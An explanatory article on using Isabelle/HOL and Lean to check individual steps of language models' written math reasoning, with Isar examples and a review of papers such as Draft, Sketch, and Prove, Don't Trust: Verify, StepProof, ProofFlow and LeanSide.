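# Checking the steps of language-model proofs with Isabelle/HOL and other proof assistants

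## What does it mean for a proof assistant to check one step of a model's reasoning?

Large language models usually work through a mathematics problem in writing before they give an answer. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Each step in it, often a single sentence, makes a claim based on the problem's conditions or on earlier steps. The text has the tone and layout of a proof even when a step doesn't follow from what came before, so a reader must check each step to know whether the reasoning is valid.

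A proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover, is a program that mechanically checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Two of the best known are Isabelle, which dates from the 1980s, and Lean. People have mostly used these programs to check complete proofs, but researchers now also use them to check single steps of a language model's argument. The step is translated into the formal language, and the proof assistant tests whether the translated version follows from what came before.

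### Right answers, wrong steps

Betty wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars, and she has half of the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? The answer is 5 dollars. Suppose a model writes that the grandparents give 20 dollars, and then that 15 and 20 make 45. The two mistakes cancel, and the model still ends at 5. Anyone who compares only the final answer with the key will mark the solution correct.

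The same thing can happen without an arithmetic error. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from logic. The premises are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", and the question is whether C follows. The solution in the example correctly derives B from A and "if A then B". It then derives C from B and "if A then B", which is a mistake because both can be true while C is false. The second step needed "if B then C". The solution still correctly answers that C follows from the premises.

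The pattern also appears in real model output. *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, manually analyzes solutions that scoring models had picked as the best of several. Some of these solutions reached the correct final answer through incorrect intermediate steps, and the analysis puts them in a separate category.

In training, answer supervision gives a whole solution one label based on its final answer, while step supervision labels every step and so shows where the argument went wrong. A model that learns from step labels to score each step is called a process reward model. Early work got these labels from people. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did this on a large scale for competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024), and reported that a reward model trained on step labels picked out correct solutions more reliably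 than one trained on final answers. But human step labels are expensive, and annotators disagree about them. Kamoi and colleagues point to a later benchmark whose makers discarded 30% of the annotated solutions because agreement was low.

A common substitute estimates step labels from answers. It takes a solution up to some step *s*, has a model finish it *n* times, and counts how often the final answer *aᵢ* matches the true answer *a\**:

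q(s) = (1/n) · Σ 1[aᵢ = a\*]

This also takes a lot of computation (eight model calls per step for some of the reward models that Kamoi and colleagues compare). A high *q* means only that the model tends to reach the right answer from that point, so the line about 20 dollars would score well if the model often recovered and reached 45.

A mechanical checker needs neither annotators nor repeated sampling, provided the steps are in a form it can parse. Some evidence that such checking is worthwhile comes from outside mathematics. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (2026) studied the assessment of bias in medical studies, where published guidelines fix the decision rules, and used a rule-based program to check the intermediate decisions. It reports F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) 6.5% higher with rewards for checked steps than with rewards for checked final labels. Because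 the program applies guidelines rather than checking proofs, the result supports step supervision in general more than it supports proof assistants.

### The kernel and the logic

Isabelle's proof checking is trusted because of a design that goes back to the 1970s. *Isabelle*, Paulson's history of the system he created, traces this design to the computer scientist Robin Milner, who wanted something between fully automatic proving, which looked far too hard, and checking each tiny inference by hand, which was far too tedious. Milner's group wrote every inference rule of the logic as a programming function that takes theorems and returns a new theorem. No other part of the program can create a theorem. Users can then write any proof-search programs they like on top of these functions.

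The kernel is the small trusted core that contains these rules. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) explains that the kernel rejects any step it cannot reproduce. Every accepted theorem must pass through the kernel, so a faulty search program can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. According to the same work, no known kernel bug had affected a user's proof in the preceding 20 years. Earlier systems of this kind were less reliable. Paulson recalls that users of LCF, Isabelle's predecessor, found a serious bug every year or so. Given today's record, Isabelle's acceptance of a proof is very strong evidence for the formal claim, although that claim may differ from the one the model made in English.

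Isabelle/HOL is Isabelle used with higher-order logic, the most common choice among the several logics it supports. In first-order logic, "for all" ranges over individual objects such as numbers, while in higher-order logic it can also range over functions and properties. Ordinary induction needs a "for all" over properties: *for every property Q, if Q holds of 0 and carries over from each number to the next, then Q holds of every natural number*. Every expression also has a type, such as `nat` for natural numbers or `real` for real numbers, and Isabelle rejects expressions whose types do not fit together.

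### The question Γ ⊢ P

Write P for the claim that a step makes, and Γ (gamma) for its context, which means the assumptions and earlier results that the step may use. A step-level check asks whether

Γ ⊢ P

The sign ⊢ means "proves". The formula means that P can be derived from the statements in Γ using only the rules of the logic. The check assumes the statements in Γ and does not test whether they are true. A whole-solution check is stricter because it requires a formal proof of the formal problem statement with nothing left unproved.

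The verdict on a step can depend on what we choose to include in Γ. The faulty step in the logic example fails if Γ contains only the two facts it cites, but passes if Γ contains all the premises, because C follows from those even though the step gives a bad reason for it. For logic problems, Kamoi and colleagues include only the cited facts and use an automatic solver called Z3, which searches for a way to make those facts true and the conclusion false, and rejects the step if it finds one. Isabelle checks tend to accept more steps, because the search for a proof may use any assumption of the theorem, including ones that the step never mentions.

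Isabelle's structured proof language, Isar, has a line of just this shape:

```
have "P" using facts by method
```

Isar is convenient for checking steps because its proofs state each intermediate claim P in the text. In many other proof assistants, a proof is a script of commands. De Lon, Koepke and colleagues (2021) remark in *The Isabelle/Naproche Natural Language Proof Assistant* that one can hardly understand such a script without running it and watching the intermediate states. Only a few Isar keywords matter for step checking.

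| Isar text | What it does |
|---|---|
| `have "P"` | States P as an intermediate claim, which then needs a proof |
| `then` | Hands the fact just established to the proof of the next claim |
| `using facts` | Hands over further facts by name; `assms` stands for the theorem's assumptions |
| `by method` | Runs a proof method, which must finish the proof of the claim, or the line fails |
| `show ?thesis` | States the goal of the whole proof, which `?thesis` abbreviates |
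| `thus` | Short for `then show` |

A proof method is an automatic procedure that tries to prove a claim from the given facts. The method `simp` rewrites the claim with known equations until nothing remains to prove, `blast` searches through logical inferences, and `metis` searches for a proof from a list of lemmas the author supplies. Proof methods are needed because a step in ordinary mathematics is rarely a single inference. *Verification of human-level proof steps in mathematics education* (Dietrich and Buckley, 2008) gives the example of concluding that a is in V because U is a subset of V and a is in U. Any textbook would do this in one step, but it takes seven inferences in natural deduction, a calculus in which each rule makes one small change to a formula.

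Often the hard part is knowing which unstated lemmas a step relies on. *IsarStep* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) shows the classic proof that √2 is irrational side by side in prose and in Isar. Where the prose goes from 2b² = a² to "Hence a is even", the Isar version has `then have "even a"` followed by a call to `metis` with named lemmas. The step relies partly on the fact that a product is even exactly when at least one of its factors is, which the prose leaves to the reader.

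Isabelle's tool Sledgehammer finds such lemmas. It translates the claim and the available facts into a form that outside automatic provers can read, then runs those provers. If they find a proof, Sledgehammer tries to rebuild it inside Isabelle, so a bug in an outside prover can't make Isabelle accept an invalid proof. A language model can therefore write a claim and leave Sledgehammer to search for the justification.

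### Betty's wallet in Isar

Both versions of the paper by Kamoi and colleagues use the example of Betty's wallet to show how Isabelle checks a step. The formal text follows, with `sledgehammer` wherever a justification belongs. Isabelle ignores the comments between `(*` and `*)`, which are only for human readers.

```
theorem example:
  assumes "(wallet_cost::nat) = 100"
      (* the price *)
    and "(betty_savings::nat) = wallet_cost div 2"
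      (* Betty has half of it *)
    and "(parent_contribution::nat) = 15"
      (* the parents' gift *)
    and "(grandparent_contribution::nat) = 2 * parent_contribution"
      (* twice as much again *)
    and "(total_savings::nat) =
         betty_savings + parent_contribution + grandparent_contribution"
      (* all the money together *)
    and "(additional_needed::nat) = wallet_cost - total_savings"
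      (* what is still missing *)
  shows "additional_needed = 5"
      (* the answer under test *)
proof -
  (* step 1 *)  have "betty_savings = wallet_cost div 2"
                  sledgehammer
  (* step 2 *)  then have "betty_savings = 50"
                  sledgehammer
  (* step 3 *)  have "grandparent_contribution = 2 * parent_contribution"
                  sledgehammer
  (* step 4 *)  then have "grandparent_contribution = 30"
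                  sledgehammer
  (* step 5 *)  then have "parent_contribution + grandparent_contribution = 45"
                  sledgehammer
  (* step 6 *)  then have "total_savings = 95"
                  sledgehammer
  (* step 7 *)  then have "additional_needed = wallet_cost - total_savings"
                  sledgehammer
  (* step 8 *)  then have "additional_needed = 5"
                  sledgehammer
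  (* step 9 *)  thus ?thesis
                  sledgehammer
qed
```

The first half is the word problem, with each quantity written as a variable with a type and each sentence as an equation. `div` is whole-number division. The line after `shows` contains the model's own answer, so if the model had answered 10, the theorem would end in 10. The second half is the solution. Steps 1, 3 and 7 each repeat an assumption. Steps 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 do the arithmetic, giving 50, 30, 45, 95 and 5, and step 9 completes the proof.

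For step 4, P is the equation `grandparent_contribution = 30`, and Γ consists of the six assumptions and the claims of steps 1 to 3. P follows from just two of the assumptions, that the parents give 15 and that the grandparents give twice as much. If the model had written 20 instead, as in the solution whose errors cancel, no proof would exist, and the check would flag a mistake that does not show in the final answer. Step 6 shows why the search for facts matters even in a problem for children. The word `then` passes on only the 45 from step 5, but a proof that the total is 95 also needs Betty's own 50 dollars and the equation that defines the total, neither of which appears in the line.

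To test a single step, Kamoi and colleagues keep a real justification for only that step and mark every other step with `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof.

### From sentences to formal steps

A model writes its chain of thought in natural language, not in a formal language such as Isabelle's Isar. Any system that checks the reasoning therefore has to split the text into steps, translate each step into the proof assistant's language, and have the proof assistant try to prove each translated step.

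Splitting a solution into claims is not straightforward, because sentences and claims do not match one to one. *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers* prompts its translating model with a worked example in which Gloria sells trees to buy a cabin. The English solution has nine sentences, but the Isar version has seven `have` lines and a closing `show`, because some sentences only prepare the next one or repeat the one before.

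The second stage is autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal one. *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers* uses Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, as the translator. The model first turns the word problem into a theorem statement, then turns the solution into a proof, with the original sentences copied in as comments. It is instructed not to correct the solver's mistakes. In Gloria's story, the solution omits the 150 dollars in cash that she started with and concludes that she has 200 dollars left instead of 350, so the formal version also gives 200. If the translator corrected this mistake, the prover would have no error to find, and unfaithful translation is a weak point of the whole approach.

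Some systems don't translate the solution. In the later version of their paper, Kamoi and colleagues have a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, translate only the problem and then write the solution directly as an Isar proof. Isabelle then labels the model's own lines, so no step of the solution can lose its meaning in translation. However, these labels describe formal proofs and may not carry over to reasoning in English.

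In the third stage Isabelle searches for a proof of each formal claim from its context, and the step passes if the search succeeds.

### Step checking before language models

Programs checked the steps of informal arguments well before language models wrote any. In the Dialog project at Saarland University, students proved theorems about binary relations in their own words and symbols, and a prover judged each step as a question of the form Γ ⊢ Δ, where Δ was what remained to be shown. Dietrich and Buckley assumed that a language module had already extracted the formula from the student's sentence. Their prover looked for a derivation of at most four inferences, each of which applied one definition or theorem. If it found none, the step was either wrong or too large. On 144 steps from 17 tutoring sessions, the program agreed with the human tutors on 141. The other three were correct steps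 that it failed to verify. Some moves in the sessions fit the form Γ ⊢ P poorly. For example, "let (x, y) be in (R ∘ S)⁻¹" is a sensible start to a proof but asserts nothing that could be true or false, so the program had to recognize it by its use in the proof.

Naproche, a system from the University of Bonn, avoids the problem of free language by having authors write in a controlled English with a fixed grammar, which it translates into first-order logic. It sends proof tasks that it cannot settle itself to an external prover, which by default has three seconds for each logical task. Naproche ships with Isabelle but, as De Lon and colleagues stress, has no logical connection to Isabelle/HOL. Wirtz (2026), in *Autoformalizations in Naproche with Large Language Models*, tests how language models write such texts and defines the correctness of a statement F as above, as Γ ⊢ F. The controlled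 language has limits that Isabelle/HOL does not share. The induction principle quantifies over all properties, which cannot be expressed in a first-order language, so Wirtz has to use an induction scheme built into the system.

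## How does checking a proof sentence by sentence differ from checking it whole?

In a whole-solution check, the older method, Isabelle accepts or rejects a formal proof as a unit. In a sentence-by-sentence check, a language model translates one sentence at a time, and Isabelle tests each sentence before the model translates the next. Sentences that pass stay in place.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

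Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, wanted to find formal proofs of theorems, not to grade anyone's reasoning. They used competition problems whose statements people had already written in Isabelle. First, a person or a language model drafts a proof in ordinary language. Then another model, OpenAI's Codex, turns the draft into a sketch, which is an Isar proof that states the intermediate claims without justifying them. Finally, Sledgehammer and 11 standard proof methods try to fill each gap. One example is a proof that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. In shortened form, the sketch looks like this:

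```
theorem
  fixes a :: real
  shows "10*a ≤ 28*a^2 + 1"
proof -
  have c1: "(a - 5/28)^2 = a^2 - (10/28)*a + (5/28)^2"   <gap>
  have c2: "0 ≤ a^2 - (10/28)*a + (5/28)^2" using c1     <gap>
  have c3: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 25/28" using c2          <gap>
  show ?thesis using c3                                  <gap>
qed
```

The first claim multiplies out a square, the second uses the fact that squares are never negative, and the third multiplies everything by 28. The theorem follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The attempt fails if the tools leave any gap open. It also fails if the proof contains `sorry` or the keyword `oops`, which abandons a proof.

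Jiang and colleagues tested the method on miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems with 244 in its test half. The automatic tools alone proved 20.9% of these. With up to 100 sketches per problem, the rate rose to 39.3% using drafts written by people and 38.9% using drafts written by Google's Minerva model. When Codex had to write complete proofs, with no gaps for the tools to fill, the rate fell to 30.3%.

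Jiang and colleagues then read 50 of the Minerva drafts whose formal versions had passed. Only 29 were entirely correct. Another 16 contained a clearly wrong step, and 5 were nonsense that rephrased the conclusion. For 13 of these 21 flawed drafts, the formal proof mostly didn't follow the draft, because the automatic tools could find a proof without it. For the other 8, Codex skipped the wrong step or wrote a correct version of it.

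The method tolerates flawed drafts, which helps someone who only wants the theorem proved. This tolerance is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether the draft is right, because 42% of the drafts that passed were wrong. A pass is stronger evidence that the draft is right when the problem is too hard for the automatic tools to solve alone. Jiang and colleagues removed the problems that the tools could solve without a draft, which left 27 of the 50. Of those 27 drafts, 21 were correct, 6 had small errors, and none were nonsense.

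### Voting among verified answers

Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Trust*, checked whole solutions to choose among a model's answers. The standard method, majority voting, samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer. Their method, Don't Trust: Verify, counts only the solutions that pass a check in Isabelle. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they had no formal problem statements, so a model had to translate both the problem and the solution into Isabelle.

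The process starts with 64 solutions to each problem, which a Minerva model writes in ordinary language. Each solution then goes through these stages:

1. A language model translates the problem into an Isabelle theorem that includes the solution's final answer. It makes 10 separate translations per solution, because any one of them may go wrong.
2. For each theorem, the model translates the solution into an Isar sketch with gaps, as in Draft, Sketch, and Prove.
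3. Two filters discard theorems that probably don't match the original problem.
4. Isabelle goes through the sketch in order, using Sledgehammer and the 11 proof methods to fill the gaps. The attempt fails if any gap stays open or if part of the theorem is still unproved at the end. A solution counts as verified if at least one of its 10 attempts succeeds.
5. The most common answer among the verified solutions wins. If no solution passes, the method falls back on ordinary majority voting.

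One of the problems asks how many dromedaries are in a herd of camels and dromedaries with 180 heads and 304 humps, where camels have two humps and dromedaries have one. The theorem for a solution that answers 56 assumes `camels + dromedaries = 180` and `2 * camels + dromedaries = 304`, and its goal is `dromedaries = 56`. If another solution answers 124, which is the number of camels, its goal is `dromedaries = 124`. Isabelle cannot prove this from the same assumptions because it is false. The verified vote got this problem right, which majority voting did not.

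The filters are needed because Isabelle can confirm a wrong answer if the problem was mistranslated. For example, if the original problem asks for a positive x and the translation drops that condition, Isabelle may confirm an answer that includes a negative number. The first filter looks for theorems whose assumptions contradict each other, such as x > 0 and x < 0, because any answer can be proved from a contradiction. It replaces the goal with `False` and discards the theorem if Isabelle can still prove the goal. The second filter asks the language model whether the translation is faithful and discards the theorem if "no" is more likely than "yes".

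Some mistranslations are too subtle to catch reliably. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 1 − 2 + 3, which comes out as 3 instead of 2 if the translation uses natural numbers, because Isabelle then evaluates 1 − 2 as 0.

The results below are for solutions by the 62-billion-parameter Minerva model. GSM8K and MultiArith contain grade-school word problems, and the other three sets come from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. In the last column, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 translated the problems, while Minerva still translated the solutions.

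| Problems solved | One sample | Majority vote | Verified vote, Minerva | Verified vote, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.6% | 67.2% | 71.4% | 79.4% |
| Number theory | 12.2% | 23.7% | 31.9% | 36.1% |
| Algebra | 33.3% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| Prealgebra | 34.1% | 59.2% | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| MultiArith | 85.7% | 96.6% | 98.8% | 99.0% |

Changing only the model that translates the problems raised the GSM8K score by 8 points, so translation quality matters a lot. Geometry and probability are missing from the table because Isabelle had little support for formalizing such problems at this level.

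These percentages measure correct final answers, not correct reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also ran the method without translating the solutions, so Isabelle had to prove each theorem directly. The score fell only from 31.9% to 29.2% in number theory and from 61.8% to 60.7% in algebra. So on most of these problems, Isabelle was in effect checking the answer, and the written steps contributed little.

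The intermediate steps matter on some harder problems. In one, two numbers have a least common multiple of 3720 and a greatest common divisor of 8, and one of the numbers is 120. The automatic tools could not prove directly that the other number is 248, but they succeeded once the sketch included the solution's intermediate claim that the product of the two numbers equals 3720 · 8. Solutions that stated 248 without justification failed the check.

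### StepProof

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) lists several practical problems with checking a whole proof at once. An error in one small step makes the entire proof fail. Retranslating the proof may then introduce errors into sentences that were translated correctly the first time. Models also tend to produce noise or repeat themselves when they write a long formal proof all at once.

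A failed check also does little to help the user find the mistake, because the formal lines do not reliably match the sentences. Isabelle stops at the first error by default, as Kamoi and colleagues point out, so a single run leaves the later steps unchecked.

StepProof treats each sentence of a solution as a claim that Isabelle should be able to prove. The model first translates the problem into a theorem, then translates the first sentence of the solution into a formal step. StepProof adds this step to those already verified, and Isabelle checks them together. If the new step passes, it is kept, and the model receives both the sentence and its formal version when it translates the next sentence. If it fails, StepProof removes only that step, and the user can ask for a new translation or reword the sentence without losing the steps verified earlier.

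When a step is true but Isabelle can't prove it, the user can choose HOLD, which keeps the step on the stack as an assumption. The interface shows verified steps in green and held steps in yellow. A held step works much like `sorry`, so any later step that uses it is verified only assuming the held step is true.

When the user enters QED, StepProof combines all the steps and checks whether they prove the theorem. This final check is necessary because a proof can be incomplete even if every step is correct. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which both steps of a solution pass but prove only one direction of an "if and only if" theorem.

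Hu and colleagues acknowledge that StepProof's design has drawbacks. StepProof tries and fails to prove remarks that prove nothing, whereas a whole-solution translator can skip them. It also works best when each sentence builds on the ones before it, and it handles proofs with more structure less well. A proof by cases would be an example, since part of the argument depends on a temporary assumption. A model given the entire proof at once can capture such a structure more easily.

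### One proof in both styles

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short problem. Given that 1 < x < 2, show that √((x − 1)²) + |x − 2| equals 1. The solution has three sentences. The first says that √((x − 1)²) = x − 1 because x > 1. The second says that |x − 2| = 2 − x because x < 2. The third says that the expression therefore becomes x − 1 + 2 − x, which is 1. Both styles start from the same theorem:

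```
theorem sqrt_abs_simplify:
  assumes h0: "1 < x"
      and h1: "x < 2"
  shows "sqrt((x - 1)^2) + abs(x - 2) = 1"
```

In the whole-solution style, the model reads all three sentences and writes the entire proof below at once, apart from the explanatory comments:

```
proof -
  have h2: "sqrt((x - 1)^2) = x - 1"
    using h0 by (simp add: abs_of_nonneg)
  have h3: "abs(x - 2) = 2 - x"
    using h1 by (simp add: abs_of_nonpos)
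  (* replace both terms of the sum *)
  have "sqrt((x-1)^2) + abs(x-2) = (x-1) + (2-x)"
    (* justified by the two facts above *)
    using h2 h3 by simp
  (* x cancels, which leaves 1 *)
  also have "... = 1"
    by simp
  finally show ?thesis .
qed
```

The words `also` and `finally` join equations into a chain, and the three dots stand for the right-hand side of the previous equation. The additions in brackets give `simp` two library facts about absolute values.

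In the StepProof style, the model writes one line for each sentence, and Isabelle checks that line before the model sees the next sentence. The finished proof looks like this:

```
proof -
  (* sentence 1 *)
  have h2: "sqrt((x - 1)^2) = x - 1" using h0 by simp
  (* sentence 2 *)
  have h3: "abs(x - 2) = 2 - x" using h1 by simp
  (* sentence 3 *)
  show ?thesis using h2 h3 by simp
qed
```

The mathematics is the same, but the lines now correspond to the sentences. Suppose the second sentence had wrongly claimed that |x − 2| = x − 2. In the StepProof style, the first line would pass and the second would fail, so the user would know which sentence to look at. In the whole-solution style, Isabelle would reject the proof, and the user would have to work out which sentence the faulty line came from. That is easy with three sentences, but it gets harder when the model merges or splits sentences.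 Here it split the third sentence into two equations and a closing line.

Matching the proof sentence by sentence loses some detail. The third sentence claims that the expression becomes x − 1 + 2 − x and that this equals 1. StepProof's last line states neither claim and proves the theorem directly from `h2` and `h3`, so it would pass even if the sentence gave a wrong intermediate expression but still ended at 1.

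### The experiments on GSM8K

Hu and colleagues compared the two styles on the GSM8K test set, whose solutions average four to five steps. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, did the translation, with one worked example in its prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for a whole proof or 256 for a single step. Isabelle2024 checked the output using only its basic library, Main.

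With one attempt per solution, 6.1% of the solutions passed in full with StepProof and 5.3% with whole-solution checking. Hu and colleagues describe this as a 15.1% improvement, which is a relative figure. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so the difference is about ten solutions, which could easily be due to chance.

StepProof was also faster. For the proofs that passed, translation took 5.8 seconds on average instead of 9.5, and proving took 130 seconds instead of 215. However, the two styles may have succeeded on different problems, which could explain part of the difference.

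In a second experiment, StepProof could retry each failed step up to 10 times, which raised the share of fully verified solutions to 27.9%. Hu and colleagues compared this with a version of Don't Trust: Verify that they rebuilt with Llama 3 8B as the translator, because Minerva was unavailable and GPT-3.5 was expensive. That version reached 25.3% with 64 attempts at the whole proof.

The two retry budgets are hard to compare. Whole-solution checking had more attempts and wrote far more text, but each attempt started from nothing. StepProof had fewer attempts at each step but kept every success. Suppose that a solution has four steps and that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, independently of everything else. The chances that the solution eventually passes are then:

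Whole solution, 64 attempts: 1 − (1 − p⁴)⁶⁴

Step by step, 10 attempts each: (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)⁴

For p = 0.3, the first formula gives about 41% and the second about 89%. If random translation errors were the main obstacle, keeping the successful steps should have produced a similarly large gain. The actual gain was 2.6 percentage points, which suggests that most failures had causes that retrying doesn't fix.

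Hu and colleagues' breakdown of partial successes supports this reading. They define a solution's step pass rate as the share of its steps that Isabelle verified, so a solution with three of its six steps verified has a rate of 0.5. The second model in the table, GLM4 9B, was compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

| Share of GSM8K solutions with | Llama 3 8B, 1 attempt | Llama 3 8B, 10 attempts | GLM4 9B, 1 attempt | GLM4 9B, 10 attempts |
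|---|---|---|---|---|
| no verified step | 79.6% | 50.5% | 83.9% | 55.4% |
| at least one verified step | 20.4% | 49.5% | 16.1% | 44.6% |
| at least half of the steps verified | 14.6% | 38.1% | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| every step verified | 6.1% | 27.9% | 4.8% | 22.0% |

Even after 10 attempts, Llama 3 8B had no verified steps in half of the solutions, while more than a quarter passed completely. Steps in the same problem tend to pass or fail together. If steps passed independently, a model with no verified steps in 79.6% of four-step solutions would have all four verified in about one in 100,000, but the actual rate was 6.1%. A bad translation of the problem would produce this pattern, because every later step depends on it.

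Hu and colleagues give another reason. They found that most of the steps that could pass did so within a few attempts, and that many of the remaining sentences did not state anything provable. They also report that the models handled long chains of equations poorly and often got stuck repeating themselves.

Using only Isabelle's Main library probably lowered the scores too. Main covers whole numbers, sets and lists, but the real numbers and the square root belong to a larger library called Complex_Main. Word problems with fractions or prices in cents are therefore awkward to translate with Main alone. Hu and colleagues chose Main as a standard baseline and expect more libraries to greatly improve the results.

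The same comparison includes a score of 16.2% for majority voting with the smallest Minerva model, which has 8 billion parameters. This score isn't comparable to the StepProof figures because it counts correct final answers rather than verified proofs. It also seems too low for majority voting, since Zhou and colleagues report that the model scores 27.7% on GSM8K with 64 samples and 15.2% with a single sample.

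A larger limitation is that the GSM8K solutions are all supposed to be correct. The experiments measure how many of these solutions StepProof accepts, and even the best setup rejected 72.1% of them. The experiments do not measure how many errors StepProof catches, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%. Measuring error detection would require solutions with known mistakes.

The models are also small and old. Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, and all the experiments ran on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Hu and colleagues did not test StepProof with larger models, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how current models would do.

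### Rewriting a solution to suit the checker

Many sentences seemed impossible to formalize, so Hu and colleagues tested whether rewriting would help. They made simple changes by hand to the solutions of 100 number theory problems from MATH so that more sentences stated something provable.

| Share of number theory solutions with | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| no verified step | 35% | 32% |
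| at least one verified step | 65% | 68% |
| at least half of the steps verified | 42% | 45% |
| every step verified | 6% | 12% |

The share of fully verified solutions doubled, although that means only six more problems. The other rows changed by three points each. This may be because rewriting mostly helped solutions in which only one or two sentences had been unprovable.

One of the rewritten solutions finds the average of the two smallest positive integers u for which 14u ≡ 46 (mod 100), meaning that 14u and 46 leave the same remainder when divided by 100. The solution first divides everything by 2, including the modulus, to get 7u ≡ 23 (mod 50). It then multiplies both sides by 7 to get 49u ≡ 161 (mod 50). Since 49 is one less than 50 and 161 is 11 more than 150, this simplifies to −u ≡ 11, so u ≡ −11 (mod 50). Adding 50 to −11 once and twice gives the two smallest positive solutions,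 39 and 89, whose average is 64.

If a program splits this text at every full stop, it gets eight sentences. Hu and colleagues deleted two of them and swapped the order of two others:

| Sentence in the original solution | Change |
|---|---|
| 1. Dividing by 2 gives 7u ≡ 23 (mod 50), with the same solutions | None |
| 2. Make sure you see why | Deleted |
| 3. Multiplying by 7 gives 49u ≡ 161 (mod 50), with the same solutions, because the step can be reversed | Moved after sentence 4 |
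| 4. The inverse of 7 exists modulo 50, because 7 and 50 have no common factor | Moved before sentence 3 |
| 5. Simplifying gives −u ≡ 11, and thus u ≡ −11 (mod 50) | None |
| 6. This is the set of solutions to the original congruence | Deleted |
| 7. The two smallest positive solutions are 39 and 89 | None |
| 8. Their average is 64 | None |

Sentences 3 and 4 changed places because the third depends on the fourth. An inverse of 7 is a number that gives 1 when multiplied by 7, so it can undo multiplication by 7. Without an inverse, multiplying by 7 could introduce extra solutions. StepProof checks each sentence using only what came earlier, so the explanation has to come before the claim, though in ordinary prose it is natural to put it after.

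Deleting sentence 2 loses nothing, because it is an instruction to the reader and makes no claim. Sentence 6, also deleted, claims that the numbers with u ≡ −11 (mod 50) are exactly the solutions of the original congruence. Hu and colleagues count it as impossible to formalize, perhaps because the word "this" refers to an earlier line, but it can be written formally as an equivalence. Sentence 7 relies on it, since 39 and 89 are the two smallest solutions only if there are no others below 89. The earlier sentences contain the same information in pieces, so the rewritten proof is still sound. But Isabelle is checking an edited argument, and a careless edit could remove the sentence that contains a mistake.

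When a language model first writes its chain of thought, it could put reasons before conclusions and make one claim per sentence, which would leave less to repair. Hu and colleagues tested only edits made by people, so how well this would work is unknown.

### Later tests in Lean

Two later projects tried step-by-step checking in Lean instead of Isabelle. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) compared both styles on 184 undergraduate-level theorems with newer models, and whole-proof translation did better, reversing the earlier result. With a strong commercial model in its reasoning mode, 14.1% of the whole-proof translations (about 26 theorems) compiled without errors, compared with 0.5% of the step-by-step translations (about one theorem). Both methods allowed up to five rounds of self-correction.

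Cabral and colleagues give two reasons for the poor step-by-step result. Lean uses indentation to mark the structure of a proof, and the model struggled to keep it consistent when it wrote one step at a time. An error in one step also prevented the later steps from compiling. StepProof's stack should avoid the second problem, since it removes a failed step before the next one arrives. The result is therefore stronger evidence against writing Lean proofs piece by piece than against StepProof's design in Isabelle. But it does show that the small advantage on GSM8K may not carry over to other models and proof assistants. Cabral and colleagues also object that StepProof lets each step use all the earlier ones, even those the original argument doesn't rely on.

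The other project provides a set of proofs with real mistakes, which the GSM8K experiments lacked. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *LeanSide*, that lets students write proofs in ordinary language and get feedback from Lean on each step. They tested it in a university linear algebra course and collected 137 proofs from 23 sessions. Of these, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained at least one error, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. Experts judged 1,038 of the steps correct and 117 wrong by the standards of the course.

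Before translating a proof, LeanSide divides the text into small units and sorts them into assertions, which need a proof, and declarations, which don't. Sentences that introduce a variable or announce a strategy count as declarations, so they no longer cause failures. LeanSide then tries to prove each assertion separately. If all of them pass, it combines them and checks whether they complete the proof, much like StepProof's final check after QED.

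LeanSide rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it translated faithfully (4%). It accepted only one faithfully translated wrong step, which it mistook for a repetition of a known fact and so never tried to prove. These figures leave out 22 wrong steps whose meaning changed in translation. The rejection rate was low partly because Guo and colleagues gave the tool a library of lemmas built around the expected solutions to each exercise. The correct steps it rejected included some from unusual approaches.

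A checker's small error rate on individual steps adds up over a whole proof. LeanSide reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and marked another 4 as incomplete, so 27% of the correct proofs did not pass.

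## How can Isabelle judge one step when the other steps may be wrong?

Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so a single run can't label the steps after it. StepProof removes or holds the bad step, which suits a person working on one proof. But training a process reward model requires a label for every step of thousands of solutions, including the steps after a mistake. Kamoi and colleagues produce these labels with a method called FoVer, which runs Isabelle once for each step and uses `sorry` so that Isabelle accepts all the other steps without proof.

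### One run per step

Take the solution to Betty's problem in which two mistakes cancel. The grandparents give 20 dollars instead of 30, but 15 and 20 make 45. As an Isar proof it has the same nine steps as the correct solution, and only the number in step 4 is different. The run that tests step 4 looks like this, with the last four steps left out:

```
proof -
  have "betty_savings = wallet_cost div 2"
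    sorry                   (* step 1: granted *)
  then have "betty_savings = 50"
    sorry                   (* step 2: granted *)
  have "grandparent_contribution = 2 * parent_contribution"
    sorry                   (* step 3: granted *)
  then have "grandparent_contribution = 20"
    using assms by simp     (* step 4: UNDER TEST *)
  then have "parent_contribution + grandparent_contribution = 45"
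    sorry                   (* step 5: granted *)
  (* steps 6 to 9: granted in the same way *)
```

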